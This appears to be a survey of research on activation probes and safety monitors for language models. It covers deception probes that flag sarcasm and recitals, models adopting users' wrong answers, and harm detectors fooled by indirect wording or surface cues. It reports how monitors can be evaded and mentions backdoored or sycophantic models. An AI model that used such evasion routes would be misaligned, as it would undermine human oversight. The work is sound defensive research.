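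More context may not be enough for models to interpret polite remarks with hostile intent. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) tests models with multiple-choice questions about such remarks in Chinese dialogue. A 31-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 62.0% with the dialogue alone and 65.7% with the full scene and cast, while an 8-billion-parameter model dropped from 44.0% to 40.7%. Expert commentary raised the scores to 85.2% and 60.6%, though the commentary may give away much of the answer. Adding a definition of mock politeness to the prompt lowered both models' scores.

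Bigger models don't necessarily judge sarcastic sentences in a more human way either. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) had people and models rate sentences on 40 questions, such as how positive or sarcastic each one was. They then compared the sentences that people rated alike with those that models rated alike. The overall pattern hardly changed between Gemma models with 9 billion and 31 billion parameters. For sarcastic sentences, Llama-3.2-3B's pattern had a correlation of 0.007 with the human one in the first experiment. The valence reading that fell by 0.20 under sarcasm came from a model of the same family and size, so a model's activations can respond to a sarcastic context even when its ratings of sarcastic sentences differ from people's. But the tests differ, because many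 of the rated sentences (such as "I love your shirt, for now") came without a situation.

#### Who decides what is sarcastic

All these scores depend on someone's judgement of what the speaker meant. Three annotators for *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a Yoruba sarcasm dataset, followed the same guidelines and marked 31%, 41% and 46% of the items as sarcastic. They recognised the same signs but required different amounts of evidence. A probe trained on one annotator's labels would learn that annotator's threshold, so some answers that match those labels would be wrong according to another annotator.

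In *Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), four annotators sorted dialogue into seven types of sarcasm or none. A fifth annotator agreed fairly well with their agreed labels overall (kappa of 0.67), but matched them for only 57% of the polite sarcasm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, matched them for 10% of the polite sarcasm when it reasoned step by step and 33% when it first compared the emotions of the remark and its context.

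Writers can label their own remarks, so strangers don't have to guess what they meant. The dataset behind the robot experiment uses such labels. Chun and colleagues point out that these labels give a different picture of sarcasm from the "/s" tags that Reddit users add to their jokes. Researchers can also write the situation themselves. In *(RSA)^2* (2025), Simon tells Lara that her dress is clearly the perfect size. The dress fits in one version and is far too long in the other, which leaves little doubt about what he means.

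Testing a valence read-out may not require annotators to agree on the exact emotion. All three annotators chose different emotions in 94 of the 300 scenes that Chun and colleagues wrote, but in 38 of those 94 they still agreed on whether the speaker's feelings were positive, negative or neutral. Valence ratings would therefore be a more reliable standard than emotion labels for testing a read-out.

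### Ironic praise

People can also use negative words to express something positive, as when they tell a friend who has just cooked a superb meal, "You're a terrible cook." Researchers have hardly tested how models represent this kind of irony. *Mawqif-XT* (2026), a collection of Arabic tweets, labels sentiment and sarcasm separately, but defines sarcasm as having an intended meaning that is typically critical or mocking. The sarcastic remarks in Liu and colleagues' triplets all have positive words. Zhao and colleagues include a class for negative words with positive intent, which they call "dark joy", but combine its results with those for sarcasm.

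Ironic praise may be neglected partly because it is harder to set up. On the echo account of irony, a speaker who says "Great film" ironically can be echoing the ordinary hope that a film will be good, but "terrible cook" works as ironic praise only if someone has doubted the cooking.

The nearest example in these benchmarks is a playful insult, "you big liar", in the dialogue that Gao and colleagues used. The annotators did not consider it sarcastic, but every model labelled it as a rude, provocative form of sarcasm. Gao and colleagues blame the models' reliance on the literal wording. This is only one case, and the speaker may have been partly serious.

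Researchers need to test ironic praise, such as an affectionate "terrible", to distinguish a reversal of valence from a fixed penalty for sarcasm. Suppose "great" scores 0.5, "terrible" scores −0.5, and a sarcastic or ironic context subtracts 0.22. A sarcastic "great" then falls to 0.28, which fits the robot experiment, but an affectionate "terrible" falls to −0.72 when it should rise. A monitor with this flaw would score a friendly insult as more hostile than a sincere one.

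## Experiments with quoted, recited and attributed speech

A student who invents a grandmother's surgery to excuse late work is lying, but an actor who recites the student's line in a rehearsal is not, because nobody is claiming the words are true. A monitor for dishonesty should flag the student but not the actor, just as a hate-speech filter should allow a news report that quotes an insult. To do this, the monitor has to detect who, if anyone, is claiming that a sentence is true, as well as what the sentence means.

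### Deception probes and harmless falsehoods

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran this test on two linear probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained in 2025 to detect deception in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probes learned from different material:

- For *Instructed-Pairs*, the model was told to be honest or deceptive and given a factual statement to complete. The probe learned from the activations on the statement without its last five tokens, when it could still end truthfully or falsely.
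- For *Roleplaying*, the model played characters with a reason to lie, such as an athlete hiding a swollen ankle from a coach.

Neither set includes falsehoods told without intent to deceive, so a probe could fit the labels without detecting that intent. Gupta and colleagues therefore tested the probes on eight kinds of text that contain or invite falsehoods but aren't meant to fool anyone. In the wrong-answers game, for example, the model describes the Eiffel Tower as a trellis for dancing vines. All of these texts count as honest, so any text a probe flags as deceptive is a false positive.

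| Scenario | What the model does | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Completes a fact with its opposite, in an obviously sarcastic tone | 87% to 100% |
| Wrong-answers game | Completes a fact falsely because the rules require it | 87% to 100% |
| Counterfactual | Responds to a counterfactual prompt | 87% to 100% |
| Recital | Speaks a liar's line as an actor in rehearsal | 87% to 100% |
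| Paraphrase | Rewords a character's lie as a writing assistant | Below 36% |
| Translation | Puts a character's lie into Spanish | Below 36% |
| Alien | Completes a fact as a visitor from another planet | Below 36% |
| Medieval peasant | Completes a fact as a 14th-century farmer | 96% (Roleplaying), 4% (Instructed-Pairs) |

The Roleplaying probe had the higher rate throughout. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes don't detect an intent to deceive. They suggest the probes respond to role-play, false information, or any text related to deception, a possibility Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had acknowledged.

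The negative half of that conclusion is convincing, but none of the three suggestions alone explains every row. Paraphrased and recited lies are equally false, and the alien and the peasant are both roles. The Instructed-Pairs probe may have learned to detect an instruction to say something false, since its training statements stopped before any falsehood appeared, though the study doesn't test this. That would account for the 4%, because "wrong answers only" is such an instruction and "answer as a farmer" is not.

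Some of the low rates may also overstate how well the probes work. In the published alien example, the model correctly names Russia as the largest country, so there was no falsehood to flag. The paraphrase and translation examples surround the lie with ordinary remarks such as "Here's a paraphrased version", which may lower the score because the probes average over the whole response. A probe trained on English might also miss lies in Spanish. Testing it on real Spanish lies would show whether the low translation rate reflects the translator's role or the change of language.

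Gupta and colleagues limit their finding to these probes under these conditions and say it may not hold for other methods, training data or models. They also chose the scenarios to expose failures, so the rates don't estimate how often the probes would raise false alarms on ordinary traffic. The false positive rates also depend on the threshold. Raising it would fix much of the problem if sarcastic answers score high but real lies score higher, but no threshold would if the scores overlap. An AUROC for real lies against each honest scenario would distinguish these cases.

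### What a user says and what the model adopts

Gupta and colleagues kept the same false sentence but changed its purpose. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) also separated content from purpose, but in users' replies to a model's answers. A reply has a speech act (asking again, agreeing or objecting) and may also contain an answer, which can be right or wrong. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 200 trivia questions and then received one of several replies.

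| User's reply | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees | 2 | 8 |
| Objects, without offering an answer | 12 | 71 |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and states the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

The model moved towards whatever answer the user's reply contained, and hedging made little difference. An objection with no answer mostly just made the model's answer less stable. "I think it's", followed by the right answer, corrected a wrong answer in 29.5% of cases, while "I think you might be off" did so in 4.5%.

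Tran's scoring software mishandled negation because it searched for the right answer anywhere in the response. It counted "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" as correct when the right answer was Hopper. In one test of a Mistral model, removing responses that didn't endorse the right answer cut the number of corrections from 49 to 39.

Tran also trained a linear probe to predict from the activations whether the model's first answer was correct, then applied it unchanged after the user's reply. On questions left out of training, its AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.65 after the user pushed a wrong answer. When the user only asked again and the model stayed wrong, the probe's correctness score rose by 0.32 on average. Tran concludes that the probe tracks the answer the model sticks to rather than the correct answer.

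The evidence that the probe tracks something other than truth is mixed. Its estimate rose when the model switched to the right answer and fell when the user talked the model out of a right answer, as expected if the probe tracks truth. Only the rise when the model persisted in an error counts against that explanation, and this result held clearly on new questions in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B but not in four other models. Tran's probe also read only the model's own answers, so the experiment shows how easily a model adopts a user's claim, but not whether it still represents that claim as the user's.

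### Reading two people's beliefs

Stories about mistaken characters test ownership better, because the character and the reader disagree about the same fact. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories like one in which Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't, and the story ends with a statement about the pitcher.

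| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | Is it true? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | Yes |

Zhu and colleagues trained separate linear probes on the output of each attention head in Mistral-7B-Instruct at the last token of the text. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true, which is what an all-knowing observer would believe. Probes on most heads predicted Noor's belief no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

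If yes is +1 and no is −1, Noor's belief is the product of the first and third columns. As with "not good", a linear read-out given only the two separate facts could be right at most 75% of the time. Accuracy above 80% therefore suggests that these heads encode at least some of the product, although the best scores among about a thousand heads will be partly due to luck.

The model used this information poorly. It answered questions about a character's belief correctly 95% of the time when the character had seen the change, but only 33% of the time when the character hadn't. Adding a direction for the character's belief alone to the activations didn't help (30%). Adding a direction for disagreement between the two, "the character believes it and the observer doesn't", raised the 33% to 66% but lowered the 95% to 85%.

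### How a model links a property to its holder

A model that reads that Alice lives in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's has to keep track of which country goes with which person. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that it does so with internal tags, which they call *binding IDs*:

1. The model assigns one tag to the first pair and another to the second. The tags don't depend on the names or countries.
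2. It adds a vector for the first tag to the activations at "Alice" and "France", and one for the second tag to those at "Bob" and "Thailand".
3. When a question mentions Bob, it looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's, and uses that country to answer.

If $f$ gives the vector for a name, $g$ gives the vector for a country, and $b_k$ and $c_k$ are the two forms of tag $k$, then

$$x_{\text{Alice}} = f(\text{Alice}) + b_1 \qquad\qquad x_{\text{France}} = g(\text{France}) + c_1$$

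To test this, Feng and Steinhardt swapped the tags of the two countries in LLaMA 30B and changed nothing else. The model then gave each person the other's city, and accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the names' tags had the same effect. Swapping both restored the original pairs, with accuracy of at least 97%, and changes in random directions had almost no effect. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which models link pairs in another way, so the mechanism isn't universal.

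If models tag opinions like this, averaging can erase who holds them. Take "Anna liked the film and Bob hated it" and the same sentence with the verbs exchanged. The activations at the two verbs have the same sum in both cases:

$$\big[g(\text{liked}) + c_1\big] + \big[g(\text{hated}) + c_2\big] = \big[g(\text{hated}) + c_1\big] + \big[g(\text{liked}) + c_2\big]$$

A monitor that averages a linear score over these tokens will give the sentences the same score, whatever its weights. Activations at other tokens might still differ between the sentences, and real activations won't add up this exactly.

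#### Looking up a belief

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) found similar tags for beliefs in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In the stories it used, two characters each fill a container with a drink, unaware of what the other is doing. The model tags every character, container and drink as first or second. It stores the tags of each drink's character and container at the word for that drink.

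When asked what a story character believes, the model first retrieves the position of the right drink and only later the drink itself. Prakash and colleagues showed this by copying the activation at the last token from one story into another. In the source story, Carla came first and had tea. In the receiving story, Bob came first with beer and Carla second with coffee, so the correct answer to a question about Carla was coffee. Copying after layer 56 changed the answer to tea in all 80 cases. Copying between layers 34 and 52 changed it to beer, which was wrong for both stories. At those layers the activation encoded "the first drink", which was beer in the receiving story.

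A probe for particular drinks would therefore probably find nothing at the last token in those layers, even though the model had already selected its answer. The lookup also depends on someone asking about Carla, so a monitor that reads a text before any question arrives would have to find the belief at the word for the drink and use the tags to work out whose belief it is. All 80 stories followed one template, and the model had answered every one correctly, so the evidence covers only simple cases that the model gets right.

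#### Reading the link directly

A probe can also be built to recover the pairs themselves. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", the *propositional probes* that Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, developed produce the statements WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). They work in three steps:

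1. Probes at each token identify names and properties, such as "Greg" and "nurse".
2. The method compares the tokens within a *binding subspace*, a small set of directions in which linked tokens are similar and unlinked ones aren't.
3. It joins each property to the name it matches best.

The first step can be linear, but the comparison multiplies one token's activation by another's, so reading ownership this way takes more than a single weighted sum. It still takes very little computation.

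The probes learned from simple English templates but also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. Hidden instructions, a planted backdoor and gender bias each led the model to misreport its input, but the statements the probes extracted still matched the text. These results are encouraging for monitoring, but Feng and colleagues tested the method only in a closed world with a limited list of possible properties.

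The links may also be stored in slightly different places in different texts. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) proposes another subspace for monitoring links and finds that its position varies with the context. Shifting the subspace by the right amount improves the fit, so a monitor would need to find that amount for each new kind of text.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that we learn little from a system's internal statements unless we also know its attitude to them. Believing that a war has begun, having a war as a goal and supposing a war for the sake of argument are very different attitudes. Attributed speech raises the same difficulty. "Greg is a nurse", "Laura said Greg is a nurse" and "If Greg is a nurse, he can help" all link Greg to nursing, but the writer asserts that he is a nurse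 only in the first. A propositional probe that returned WorksAs(Greg, nurse) for all three would link the right person to the right job without showing whether the writer had asserted it.

### Whose emotion a model represents

The closest experiments to a test of attributed valence come from Anthropic. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 171 emotions from stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They averaged activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the overall mean. The resulting directions differ mainly along an axis close to valence, and their positions on it correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are.

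To test whose emotion the directions track, the researchers wrote 16 scenarios in which one person feels one emotion "but" another feels a different one, followed by a sentence that mentions both people again. When that sentence referred to one of them, for instance as "her", the reading for that person's emotion was low in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while the reading for the other person's emotion stayed low. So the model had linked each emotion to the person who felt it and retrieved it when that person was mentioned again.

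In dialogues, researchers found separate sets of directions for the current speaker's emotion and the other party's. The two sets were almost at right angles, so a read-out for the current speaker's anger would barely respond to the other party's. Neither set was specific to the user or the assistant, and dialogues between "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave the same result. The model ties emotions to the roles of current speaker and other party, which the participants swap with each turn.

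Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a direction that would show a character's emotion at every token, whether or not it mattered at that moment. They trained a probe on five kinds of dialogue and tested it on held-out cases with 15 possible emotions. It identified the correct emotion in 71% to 83% of cases for four of the kinds, but in only 39% for the fifth, in which the character discussed a neutral topic. On ordinary documents its readings were very weak, and the passages with the highest scores had little emotional content. The researchers suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the training dialogues. They suggest that any lasting record of a character's feelings is either non-linear or left in earlier tokens, where attention can retrieve it. A monitor that reads one token may therefore miss an emotion that the model could still retrieve from earlier ones.

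None of these experiments measures a valence axis on sentences like "Anna said the film was good". The 16 scenarios come close, but their narrator states each person's feelings as fact, so the person feeling the emotion varies while the narrator always vouches for the statement. The dialogue directions distinguish speakers who take turns, whereas reported speech puts one person's view inside another person's turn.

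A direct test could compare "Anna said the film was bad" with "Anna knows the film was bad". The sentences differ only in the verb and attribute the same opinion to Anna, but "knows" also commits the writer to that opinion. A read-out that tracks the writer's own valence should be clearly lower for "knows", while one that tracks the word "bad" or Anna's opinion should hardly change.

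## Tests of harmful-intent detectors when words and intent differ

Deception probes flagged an actor reciting a liar's line, although the actor wasn't trying to deceive anyone. Detectors for harmful requests can make a similar mistake, because alarming words and harmful intent usually but not always occur together.

| | Harmful intent | Harmless intent |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarming words** | A blunt request for help with a crime | "How can I kill a Python process?" |
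| **Mild words** | The same request, worded indirectly or as a joke | "Give three tips for staying healthy" |

A detector that reacted only to words would classify the blunt request and the health tips correctly, but it would flag the Python question and miss the indirect request. Researchers have now tested linear probes on all four combinations. They have many measurements of harmless requests with alarming words, but their measurements of harmful requests with mild words are recent and concern indirect wording. The closest tests with sarcasm used text classifiers, and the closest test with negation used short statements instead of requests.

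### Alarming words with harmless intent

Text filters mistook mentions of insults for uses of them long before anyone built probes for harmful intent. For example, a moderator who quotes an insulting comment while explaining that it was removed mentions the insult without using it. According to *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024), van Aken and colleagues listed such mentions in 2018 as one class of false positives in toxic-comment classifiers. The problem is worst for *counterspeech*, replies that oppose hate, because a reply often repeats what it condemns. Meta has published advice on keeping counterspeech from being mislabelled as hate, which makes the person objecting responsible for avoiding the error. In the 2024 paper, teaching a system the difference between use and mention reduced the error.

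HateCheck, a set of tests that Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, covers negation as well as quotation. Some of its hateful statements deny something positive about a group, and some of its harmless ones deny something hateful. A filter that ignores "not" therefore misses these hateful statements and wrongly flags the harmless ones. The quotation tests include replies that repeat or directly refer to a hateful remark in order to condemn it.

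Röttger and colleagues later wrote XSTest, the source of the Python question. Its 250 harmless prompts have become the usual test of whether a harm probe gives false alarms because of particular words. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that their probes flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts. The same problem occurs in specialist fields. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that frequently flag legitimate questions containing sensitive biological terms.

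Figures of speech can also cause errors, which may come from the probe or from the model. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested a monitor called Latent Guard on a request for synonyms of "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered the request. The monitor flagged it when reading the activation at the request's last token, but not at the formatting tokens that follow. Gemma-3-12B refused the request, and the monitor flagged it only at the formatting tokens. By that point the activation seems to reflect the model's refusal, so a monitor that reads it there repeats the model's error.

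#### Requests on the same topic

Some probes hardly ever flag XSTest's 250 harmless prompts. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) built a difference-of-averages probe for each of five models with up to 32 billion parameters, and none flagged more than 3 of the prompts. However, the probes' harmful training examples came from AdvBench, a collection of direct commands, whereas many of XSTest's prompts are questions. The low counts may therefore partly reflect the prompts' form rather than their harmlessness.

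Schwarz's main test removes some of that advantage. It uses 70 pairs of requests with the same topic and a similar form, where one asks for a harmful action and the other for legitimate work. For example, a request to analyse a malicious program during an authorised investigation shares most of its technical vocabulary with a request to adapt the program for an unauthorised attack. Each read-out kept the threshold that had caught about 95% of harmful requests like those it was trained on. Schwarz also tried logistic regression and two non-linear classifiers, with thresholds set the same way.

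| Share flagged | Difference of averages | Other classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in the pairs | 94% to 100% | 20% to 67% |
| Harmless requests in the pairs | 69% to 99% | 0% to 21% |
| Harmless prompts in XSTest | 0% to 1.2% | 0% |

The difference-of-averages read-outs caught nearly all the harmful requests by flagging almost everything on a dangerous topic. The other classifiers did not flag most of the legitimate requests, but they missed at least a third of the harmful ones. A developer who had tested either kind only on XSTest would have expected almost no false alarms.

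Moving the threshold reduces errors but still leaves many. The AUROC of the difference-of-averages read-outs fell from above 0.99 on the original test to between 0.70 and 0.86 on the pairs. When thresholds were chosen on some of the pairs and tested on the rest, the two error rates still averaged 23% to 33%.

The read-outs did carry some information about the requested action, since the harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of the pairs. A monitor can't use this comparison, because real requests don't come in pairs. Suppose the harmful request scores 9 and the harmless one 8 in one pair, while in a pair on a less alarming topic they score 5 and 4. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request at 5 also flags the harmless one at 8.

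Probes trained on the matched pairs did much better, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on held-out pairs. But a classifier trained the same way on only the words of the requests reached 0.95, and adding the activations to it gave no clear improvement. The harmful and harmless requests must still differ in wording, perhaps in their verbs. A probe can therefore learn to separate the harmful requests from the harmless ones in these pairs, but its success doesn't show that it detects intent.

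### What the usual datasets teach a probe

The way researchers usually train harm probes helps explain the false alarms. They take harmful prompts from one collection and harmless prompts from another, and the two collections differ in many ways besides intent. For example, Llorente-Saguer (2026) reports in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* that every AdvBench prompt ends in a full stop, but almost no prompt does in Alpaca, a popular collection of ordinary instructions. A classifier that checks only the final punctuation mark can separate the two with an AUROC above 0.99.

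Wang and colleagues tested what happens when such accidental differences change. They combined Alpaca with one of two collections of harmful prompts, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and trained probes on the last token's activation in seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes correctly classified at least 98.8% of held-out prompts from the same collections. They detected between 0% and 43% of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two entirely harmful collections not used in training.

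The worst results suggest that the probes had learned something misleading. A probe on Gemma-3-27B caught none of the HarmBench prompts and 1.2% of those in AdvBench, when random guessing would have caught about half. One possible reason is that the harmful training examples, from ForbiddenQuestions, are questions, while the harmless ones, from Alpaca, are largely instructions. A probe could fit that training set by classifying questions as harmful and instructions as harmless, and it would then miss AdvBench's harmful instructions. Wang and colleagues do not test this explanation, but they conclude that the probes rely on how people phrase instructions as well as on trigger words.

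One test of whether the probes respond to phrasing used requests that GPT-4o had made harmless by replacing the dangerous terms, as in "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these requests. When GPT-4o then rephrased them, keeping the harmless meaning, the probes flagged at most 17%. Trigger words can't explain the higher rates, because the edited requests no longer contained any. However, some of the edits produced unnatural English, which may account for part of the effect.

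Word choice alone can also explain the high scores on familiar data. A *naive Bayes* classifier, which combines the evidence from individual words or short phrases, was right 84% to 100% of the time without using activations. Activations do add some information beyond the words. The probes that Tsatsos trained on four models had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On the second collection, the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the best text-only classifier scored 0.64, so the gap was as little as 0.03.

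When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was safe, the models classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts correctly. The failure on those collections therefore lies in the probes and their training data. However, the models were answering a different prompt, one that asked for a judgement, so the answer may not have been available at the token where the probes were applied.

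#### An AUROC below 0.10

*The Illusion of Intent* reports a more extreme effect of vocabulary. Removing the most telling words lowered the AUROC of linear probes on several models from 1.0 to below 0.10. The paper interprets this as strong reliance on surface features, which is probably right but doesn't fully explain the size of the drop. If a probe only counted those words, removing them should lower its AUROC to about 0.5, not below 0.10.

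An AUROC of 0.10 means that the average harmful prompt scores about 1.8 spreads below the average harmless one, by the bell-curve formula given earlier. Something in the edited text must be shifting the scores in the wrong direction.

For a difference-of-averages probe, losing a cue is not enough to do this. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the harmful and harmless averages in the $i$th number of the activation. The gap between the average scores of the two classes is

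$$\frac{1}{\lVert d \rVert}\sum_i d_i^2$$

If an edit makes the harmful prompts match the harmless ones in some of these numbers, it removes those terms from the sum. The remaining terms are squares, so the gap can shrink to zero but can't become negative. To reverse the ranking, the edit has to push the harmful prompts past the harmless ones, which could happen if the harmful prompts lost their alarming words while the harmless prompts kept a few. The ranking can also reverse with logistic regression, which can give a feature a weight that works against the correct answer as long as stronger features compensate. If the edit removes the stronger features, the opposing one determines the ranking.

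Either way, flipping the probe's sign wouldn't fix the inversion, because the flipped probe would be wrong about every unedited prompt. No single threshold works for both edited and unedited prompts. The result doesn't show that negation or sarcasm would invert a harm probe, because deleting words is different from reversing their meaning.

As a remedy, *The Illusion of Intent* proposes *contrastive intent probing*, which trains on pairs of prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent. The shared words cancel out of the difference of averages, so this should help for the same reason as training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences. In a pilot, the method did substantially better than standard probes on pairs with the same vocabulary. Schwarz's text-only classifier is a reason for caution here too, because such pairs can still differ in other ways that a probe could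 learn.

#### Evidence that harmful intent is linear

Llorente-Saguer reaches a more favourable conclusion about linear probes. The study fitted directions in 12 small models from four families, using 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, all with the final punctuation removed. Some of the models were versions that other developers had altered to remove the tendency to refuse. The best method reached an average AUROC of 0.982 and detected 80% of harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 1%. It also transferred to HarmBench and JailbreakBench, with average AUROCs of at least 0.96. Removing the tendency to refuse changed the AUROC by no more than 0.003, so the probes were not just detecting an impending refusal.

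This result does not necessarily contradict the collapse that Wang and colleagues found on HarmBench, because the two studies measure different things. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold, which can fall to zero if every score on a new collection shifts downwards. Such a shift does not affect AUROC as long as the scores keep their order. The studies also trained on different collections, and commands from AdvBench may resemble the prompts in HarmBench more than the items in ForbiddenQuestions do.

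In Llorente-Saguer's test on alarming but harmless text, harmful prompts from the three collections were separated from XSTest's harmless ones with an AUROC of at least 0.975. This result is weaker than it appears because the harmful prompts didn't come from XSTest's own harmful set, which has matching words, so a probe could have used differences in style. In Schwarz's study, text-only classifiers trained to separate AdvBench from XSTest's harmless prompts reached 0.976 and 0.987. On Schwarz's matched pairs, their scores fell to 0.54 and 0.57, while the activation read-outs stayed at 0.70 or above.

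Harmful requests are linearly separable from harmless ones in many models, and the activations carry more information than a word count. Neither finding establishes that harmful intent has a single direction. Llorente-Saguer compared a direction based on the last token with one based on each activation dimension's highest value across all tokens. Both worked well, but they were about 73 degrees apart in the same layer, and removing the first from the activations hardly affected detection with the second.

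The study also reports an *effective AUROC*, defined as

$$\max(\text{AUROC},\ 1 - \text{AUROC})$$

Replacing an AUROC below 0.5 with one minus its value is reasonable for methods that find a direction without labels, since they don't identify which end is harmful. Llorente-Saguer's labelled methods didn't need this correction. On reversed text, it would turn an AUROC of 0.10 into 0.90 and make an inverted monitor look like a good one.

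### Negated statements about groups

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, come closest to testing negation itself. They compared statements such as "the group is inferior" and "the group is not inferior", using 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters.

Their method builds on *contrast-consistent search*, which trains a linear probe without labels. It appends "Yes" and "No" to each statement and records the model's activations for both versions. Training pushes the probe's scores for the two versions to add up to 1 and to be far apart. The score for the "Yes" version estimates how strongly the model represents the statement as true.

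A matched pair therefore has four scores. Let $s_Y$ and $s_N$ be the scores of the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and let $h_Y$ and $h_N$ be those of the harmful statement. Accepting the safe statement should go with rejecting the harmful one, so $s_Y$ should be close to $h_N$, and $s_N$ close to $h_Y$. *Polar consistency* measures departures from this pattern:

$$PC = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s_Y - h_N)^2 + (s_N - h_Y)^2\right] \cdot \text{sign}(s_Y - h_Y) \cdot \text{sign}(h_N - s_N)$$

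The best value is zero, despite the name. A negative value means that the "Yes" and "No" versions disagree about which statement the model prefers. The *contradiction index* is high when the model accepts both statements or rejects both:

$$CI = s_Y h_Y + s_N h_N$$

The first two rows of the table are examples that Sadiekh and colleagues give, and the other two apply the formulas to simple failures.

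| Behaviour of the probe | $s_Y$ | $s_N$ | $h_Y$ | $h_N$ | $PC$ | $CI$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Accepts the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Ignores "not" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Always undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Neither polar consistency nor the contradiction index distinguishes a correct probe from a perfectly inverted one, so Sadiekh and colleagues also report accuracy. Polar consistency is also unreliable for a probe that ignores "not". It takes its ideal value of zero when the scores tie exactly, but differences of 0.01 between them can move it to about 0.65 or -0.65. The contradiction index does detect this failure.

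The main negation dataset has 625 pairs. "Not" is about equally common in the harmful statements (53%) and the safe ones (48%), because some harmful statements deny something good about a group. Checking only for "not" would therefore be about 53% accurate, and checking only for favourable or unfavourable words would do little better. A read-out has to use the two in combination, as with "good" and "not bad".

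To check whether the probes were responding to the meaning of "not", Sadiekh and colleagues replaced it with the meaningless marker "ttt", which removes the negation but keeps an extra token in the same place. In the larger models, polar consistency changed by 0.27 on average and the contradiction index by 0.32. The changes were only 0.03 and 0.07 when they replaced the negated pairs with a mixture of negated and reworded ones. This is decent evidence that the word "not" affects these probes beyond the effect of adding a token. An unfamiliar marker could also disturb a model in ways unrelated to negation, but other markers gave similar results, especially in larger models.

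However, the probes were far from reliable. Among models with at least 2 billion parameters, only 28% of layers reached 75% accuracy on the negated and mixed pairs taken together. A linear read-out can achieve at most 75% on a balanced set of negations if the model hasn't stored the combination. In the layers that reached 75%, the median contradiction index was 0.41, not much better than the 0.50 of a probe that is always undecided. The analysis of the marker also left out every layer with an accuracy below 62.5%.

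The study concerns what a model accepts, not what a user wants. A probe could separate these statements by tracking whether the model agrees with them, without representing harm. The study also trained its probes on affirmative and negated statements together, so it doesn't show how a harm monitor trained on plain requests would handle a negated one.

### Mild words with harmful intent

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured how often monitors miss harmful requests that use mild words. Karne worded 647 harmful requests indirectly, directly and bluntly, and language models and two human annotators checked that the intent stayed the same. Karne applied a linear probe to the last token of each request in Gemma-4-31B-IT, with a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts.

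| Wording | Requests the model answered | Flagged by the linear probe | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 340 of 647 | 43% | 0.91 |
| Direct | 71 of 647 | 79% | 0.98 |
| Blunt | 12 of 647 | 94% | 1.00 |

The probe missed more than half of the indirect requests. Its AUROC was still 0.91, so most of these requests scored higher than most harmless prompts but below the threshold. The probe flagged 67% of the indirect requests that the model refused but only 21% of those the model answered, where a miss does the most harm. Text classifiers that don't use the model's activations had the same weakness, flagging 15% to 59% of the indirect requests and 76% to 99% of the blunt ones.

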